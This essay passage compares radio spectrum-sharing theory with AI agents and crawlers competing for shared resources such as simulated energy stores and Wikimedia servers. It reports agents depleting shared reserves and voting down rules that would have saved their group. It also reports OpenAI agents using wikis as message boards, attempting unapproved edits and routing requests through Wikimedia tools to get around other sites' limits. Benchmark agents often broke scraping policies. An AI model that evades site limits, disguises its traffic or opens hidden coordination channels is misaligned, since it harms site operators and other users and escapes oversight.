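Those models are now old, but newer ones can still exhaust a shared reserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four electricity users with a common energy store. In each run, all four agents used the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3). Each had instructions to keep its own supply going. They could not communicate, but they could store energy privately or cut their demand.

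All three models preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate over the first 12 rounds, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest. The agents then had less energy for their own later needs.

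Selfishness alone does not explain this. The researchers calculated that four selfish users would sustain the reserve if each gave the next round 95 per cent of the weight of the current one. The agents behaved more like users who care much less about the future. Prompting may help, since *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a resource better.

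Letting agents make their own rules is less reliable. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of the GovSim fishery wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could punish large catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted them down. The paper also reports that agents sacrificed both their peers and themselves, and that the researchers could steer this tendency.

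### Reading a history instead of learning from it

The radios in earlier sections changed their policies after thousands of transmissions. Most of these agents did nothing comparable. Their models stayed fixed, and only the text or numbers they received changed from round to round:

| Experiment | What carried over between decisions | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Recent demand, p and group membership | 20 runs of 500 rounds per setting |
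| Mori and Johnson | Recent attendance and the agent's own results | 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds |
| Huang and colleagues, shared server | Reports on allocations and losses | 3 runs of 5 rounds per prompt |
| Ezaki and colleagues | The latest shared report and the agent's own requests | 12 or 24 groups per condition |
| Paliskara and colleagues | The agent's working record and any messages | Usually 20 runs per scenario and arrangement |

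Johnson's agents came closest to learning, but they adjusted one number outside the language model. The other agents could adapt only by reading what had happened. This can be much faster than trial and error. One report of a successful request was enough to send nearly all of Ezaki and colleagues' agents to a server they had been avoiding. But because the models themselves did not learn from rewards, these experiments do not test whether rewards would gradually teach language models to transmit more and more often or to punish a rival.

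Ezaki and colleagues tested how well fixed choice probabilities explain their results. They estimated the probability of each choice from 11 groups and used it to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.06 jobs. The agents thus behaved much as if they chose at random, with probabilities set by the prompt. Those probabilities were not entirely stable, however. In repeated tests under the same conditions, the share of Luna agents that chose server A without news of a success ranged from 27 to 52 per cent.

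## Which conditions of the radio results hold for deployed AI agents

The radio results depend on conditions such as whether a sender loses its own packet in a collision and whether stations can identify one another. Only some of these conditions hold for deployed AI agents. Public websites allow a comparison because automated visitors from many companies compete with one another and with human readers for the same servers.

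Many of these visitors are crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find, often to train language models. Others are agents that load pages to complete a task for a user. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data showing that crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. A crawler may follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so the case shows more about how automated users with different owners share a resource than about how language models behave.

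### Automated traffic on Wikipedia

In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from its projects had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of scrapers (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but caused at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic.

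Bots cost Wikimedia more because they also load obscure pages, which a more distant core data centre has to supply. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them. On these figures, the average page view by a bot causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

The extra load leaves less room for surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 presidential debate, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

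A website has limited capacity, like a radio channel, but many crawlers can use the same copy of its content. If ten companies each download the same million pages, the servers handle ten million requests, when a shared copy would have required only one million. Wikimedia staff Petrillo and Müller add in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams within one large company may take the same data. Crawlers could therefore make fewer requests without giving up any data, whereas radios on a crowded channel can only divide the time slots.

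### Who pays for overuse

When two radios' transmissions collide, both radios lose a packet. Even so, selfish users in MacKenzie and Wicker's model shared a channel well only if each attempt to transmit also substantially reduced the sender's payoff. A web crawler's request usually succeeds, and the website pays most of the cost of answering it. The crawler's operator suffers only when the website's servers are overloaded, and by then other users suffer too.

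This happened in May 2026 to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers queries about Wikimedia's public database. Wikimedia's engineers describe the failure in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), on their task tracker, Phabricator. Scrapers sent so many queries that the service timed out for many users. Its built-in limiter then rejected updates from the program that keeps its index current. As the index fell behind, another automatic safeguard slowed requests to Wikidata itself, so the scrapers also affected people who were not using the query service.

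The AI companies may eventually suffer some of the harm themselves. The foundation, quoted in FlowingData (2025), says that human page views fell by roughly 8 per cent from the same months of 2024, and attributes the fall to generative AI and social media. Fewer readers could mean fewer volunteers to write and correct the articles that AI companies use. But this loss would be gradual, and a company that stopped crawling would still be harmed by other companies' crawling. In this respect the incentives resemble those of the shared energy store in the laboratory experiments more than those of a radio channel.

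### Knowing who else is there

To punish only the offender, radios had to detect a deviation quickly and identify the radio responsible. A crawler can detect slow or refused responses but cannot see the other crawlers. The website records every request but often can't identify who sent it.

Programs identify themselves to a website with a label called a user agent. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found 19,250 different labels in 40 days of logs from 36 websites run by their university. Only 405 belonged to known bots. Many of the others were probably ordinary browsers, but some bots use generic labels or pretend to be something else, and Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can claim to be "AIbot".

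Operators can also hide where their requests come from. In *Dr Strangebot, or how I learned not to worry* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), Wikimedia engineers complain about residential proxies, which pass a scraper's requests through devices in people's homes so that the requests appear to come from many unrelated households.

During the query service outage, engineers based their first limits on a sample of one in 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects. The sample missed one scraper, and the outage continued over the weekend. On Monday they found the scraper in the service's own logs and blocked or slowed its requests, which ended the excess timeouts.

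They could do this without knowing who owned the scraper, and they named no operator in their account. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation later investigated agents it linked to OpenAI. In October the foundation said these agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, and might have contributed to the May outage. A website can therefore defend itself quickly against a pattern of requests, but it may take months to identify the company responsible.

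Boursier and Perchet's impossibility theorem covers radios that observe only their own rewards. It does not apply directly to websites, which observe far more, but a crawler whose traffic looks like that of many human readers reduces that advantage.

### An etiquette rule that binds nobody

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to state which pages each bot may load. Many also use it to set a minimum wait between requests, although the official standard doesn't include this. The file resembles a radio etiquette rule, except that it isn't legally binding and crawlers need no certificate before they go online.

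The minimum wait also restricts each bot separately. With a 30-second wait, one bot can load 2,880 pages a day, and a thousand bots that obey the rule can together load about 33 pages a second. A radio that listens before transmitting sends less when the channel is busy, but a crawler with a fixed wait does not slow down when more crawlers arrive.

Kim and colleagues tested compliance by changing the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. After a baseline period, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then restricted most bots to one section of the site, and finally banned most bots from all pages. For the first rule, the table shows the percentage of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two, it shows the percentage of requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt.

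| Bot and operator | Operator promised to respect robots.txt | 30-second wait | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63 | 31 | 100 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84 | 44 | 4 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40 | 0 | 3 |

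Promises therefore did not reliably predict whether a bot would obey. Some low scores may be due to impostors, because the researchers found signs that other programs had used the names of well-behaved bots. High scores for the 30-second wait are weak evidence of obedience, since many bots already waited that long before the rule existed.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as rules become stricter. Bots used for AI search fit this pattern, with compliance falling from about 90 to 35 per cent. But bots that collect AI training data complied more with the complete ban (77 per cent of the time) than with the wait (56 per cent).

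Many bots also learn of a new rule late, if at all. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week. Earlier studies disagree about compliance. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one that found AI bots complied moderately and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respected the file. Such studies can provide little evidence about scrapers that never identify themselves.

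Wikipedia requires operators of bots that edit articles to disclose them and get permission from the volunteer community. Greig reports that OpenAI's agents attempted edits without following these rules, though the edits were not published. Bots that only read pages need no approval, and no regulator appears to test how an agent shares a website before its developer releases it.

### Messages between agents

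In DARPA's contest, rival networks exchanged plans over a side channel that engineers had built for them. Language-model agents can sometimes find their own channel. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards.

Agents can leave messages without agreeing on anything. Agents that Wikimedia considers likely to be OpenAI's wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool it hosts, but Wikimedia found no sign that this led to coordination. These agents also seem to have had the same operator. Crawlers from different companies would need a way to compare their plans and a reason to keep to an agreement about how much each may load, because a message alone is no more binding than an operator's promise to respect robots.txt.

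### Shared models and changeable instructions

Identical bandit radios sometimes kept colliding because they followed the same policy, but following the same policy helped radios with common training share the spectrum. Agents built on the same language model could repeat either pattern, and in the laboratory they often crowded onto the same server.

*ScrapeBench* (2026) tested agents built on several models on 1,626 real websites whose policies explicitly prohibit scraping. With the simplest prompt, the agents often broke these policies. A hint that some websites have such policies did not help, and even the best models then complied in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. When the prompt told agents to comply, Claude's compliance rate rose to 40 per cent.

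The largest improvement came when researchers pasted the site's terms and robots.txt file into the prompt. GPT, Claude and Gemini complied in more than 70 per cent of cases, but Qwen complied in only 2.9 per cent. A website therefore cannot expect all agents to respond to the same notice. But if thousands of agents use one model, its developer may be able to change how they all behave with a single update.

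Such an update would be only a partial form of common training, which covered every radio on the channel. If one AI company made its agents more restrained, other companies' agents could use the capacity this freed, so that company alone would give up capacity but would get only part of the benefit.

Deployed agents' goals are also less stable than those of the simulated radios, whose designers fixed the reward. An agent's developer trains it, a business may add instructions, and a user gives it a task. In *ScrapeBench*, an instruction to ignore the site's rules cut compliance to 42 per cent for Gemini, 12 per cent for GPT and less than 1 per cent for Grok, though one model was an exception. An agent that usually follows a rule when shown the text may still break it if a user tells it to.

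### Getting more from elsewhere

Most of the simulated radios could use only the band they were competing for, but LAA base stations could fall back on licensed frequencies. Crawlers often have alternatives too. For example, Wikimedia offers bulk downloads of its text, which put much less strain on its servers than millions of page requests.

A Wikipedia editor who signs as HaeB objected, below a reprint of the post by Mueller and colleagues, that there had been no public bulk download of Wikimedia's media files for more than a decade. Developers therefore had no approved way to get images in bulk, and HaeB argued that this failure might be a major cause of the problem.

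The limits on individual downloads support this objection. HaeB quotes a new policy that restricts each bot to 25 megabits per second for media files. Wikimedia had 144 million files. If we assume, for illustration, that they averaged 4 megabytes each, a bot that obeyed the limit would need almost six years to copy them all.

Mueller replied that bulk downloads might help researchers and volunteer developers but would not necessarily stop companies from scraping. Her team also saw scrapers taking content that was already available in bulk or through the foundation's paid service. She suggested this was because companies prefer one tool that works on every website to one just for Wikimedia. A cheaper alternative therefore reduces overuse only if operators find it convenient enough to use.

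Agents can also use one website to get around limits on another. According to Greig, Wikimedia found that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its citation tool and Etherpad to fetch data from other sites. If this had worked, those sites would have received the requests from Wikimedia and might have blamed it instead of OpenAI. A simulated radio with a fixed list of channels and power levels has no comparable option.

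### Blocking, identification and payment

Unlike a radio, which can't prevent a neighbour from transmitting, a website can refuse a request, and many now do. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that site owners banned AI crawlers completely in robots.txt more often than any other bots. By default, one large network blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertising on newly added domains.

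Blocking crawlers can also hurt the website. Search engines traditionally took content from sites but sent visitors back. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15 per cent when it did not. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but if they did, sites would have less reason to admit crawlers. *terms.txt* also cites the internet company Cloudflare, which says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. A small site that blocks a large company's crawler may therefore hurt itself more than the company.

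Wikimedia has tried to reward bots for identifying themselves. In March 2026, about a third of requests to its programming interfaces came from unidentified users. The foundation announced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for identified users, with an exemption for bots approved by the volunteer community (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). An honest operator gains by identifying itself under this scheme, but a scraper can still pose as a human reader and load ordinary web pages.

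Digital signatures would make such identities harder to fake. An operator would sign each request with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against the operator's public key. A program that falsely called itself GPTBot would fail the check. But signatures would not expose a scraper that claims to be an ordinary browser, and a site that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away human readers. If new identities were free, an operator could also create a thousand and claim a separate limit for each.

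*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) develops a way to recognise web agents from technical traces, even when they don't identify themselves. This could help a site limit disguised agents, but it can't establish who gave an agent its instructions. Signed requests would be stronger evidence of which operator was responsible. Knowing the operator matters for liability, which members of both parties raised at a US Senate hearing shortly before Greig's article appeared in October 2026.

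Other proposals would improve the rules that agents receive. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a standard way for sites to state what agents may do. *terms.txt* criticises robots.txt for being only a statement of preference and proposes a protocol for consent and payment. *Get In, Decide, Prove* mentions machine-readable terms with signed receipts, which could later help prove what an operator had agreed to. None of these documents would by itself stop an agent that ignored it.

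Payment is easier to enforce on a website than in a radio band, because the site can count each customer's requests and cut off those who don't pay. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* describes partnerships that give these companies faster, higher-volume access than they could get by scraping. The financial terms are not public. The service is shared infrastructure that moves heavy users off the pages people read.

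The deals have revived the argument between property and commons that divides spectrum policy. *Mining the commons* finds them uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing off of a shared resource for private gain, though it accepts that charging for heavy traffic can look like common sense. Petrillo and Müller say the foundation does not want a wall around Wikipedia, because its mission is to give the world access to knowledge. It asks heavy users to help pay for the infrastructure, while the content remains free.

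### How far the comparison holds

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) argues that miscoordination, conflict and collusion can arise in many kinds of systems because these failures depend on the agents' incentives. The opposing view is that language-model agents differ too much from radios for the comparison to be useful. Unlike a radio that learns only from acknowledgements, a language-model agent can read a website's terms, explain why its task is urgent or offer to come back later.

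Whether a radio result applies to deployed AI agents depends on the kind of result. An equilibrium argument depends on what agents want, what they can do and what they observe. If a crawler gains from each extra page and the burden falls on others, its operator has an incentive to overuse the site, whether the crawler is a simple script or a capable agent. Results about learning, such as the endless collisions of identical bandit radios, depend on a particular algorithm, so applying them to AI agents requires separate evidence.

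Reasoning does not remove bad incentives. The engineers in DARPA's contest and the bidders in the American spectrum auctions could reason and communicate, but some still used aggressive transmission or coded bids when it served their interests. More capable agents may likewise get better at sharing a website or at evading its limits.

AI agents still differ from the radios in their ability to follow written norms. No simulated radio could have responded to a page of legal terms as GPT, Claude and Gemini did in *ScrapeBench*. People can also use this ability without retraining a model. For example, the software that runs an agent could fetch a site's rules and put them in the prompt before the agent loads anything else. That would help with agents whose operators want them to comply, but for other agents a website would still need limits that it can enforce on its own servers.
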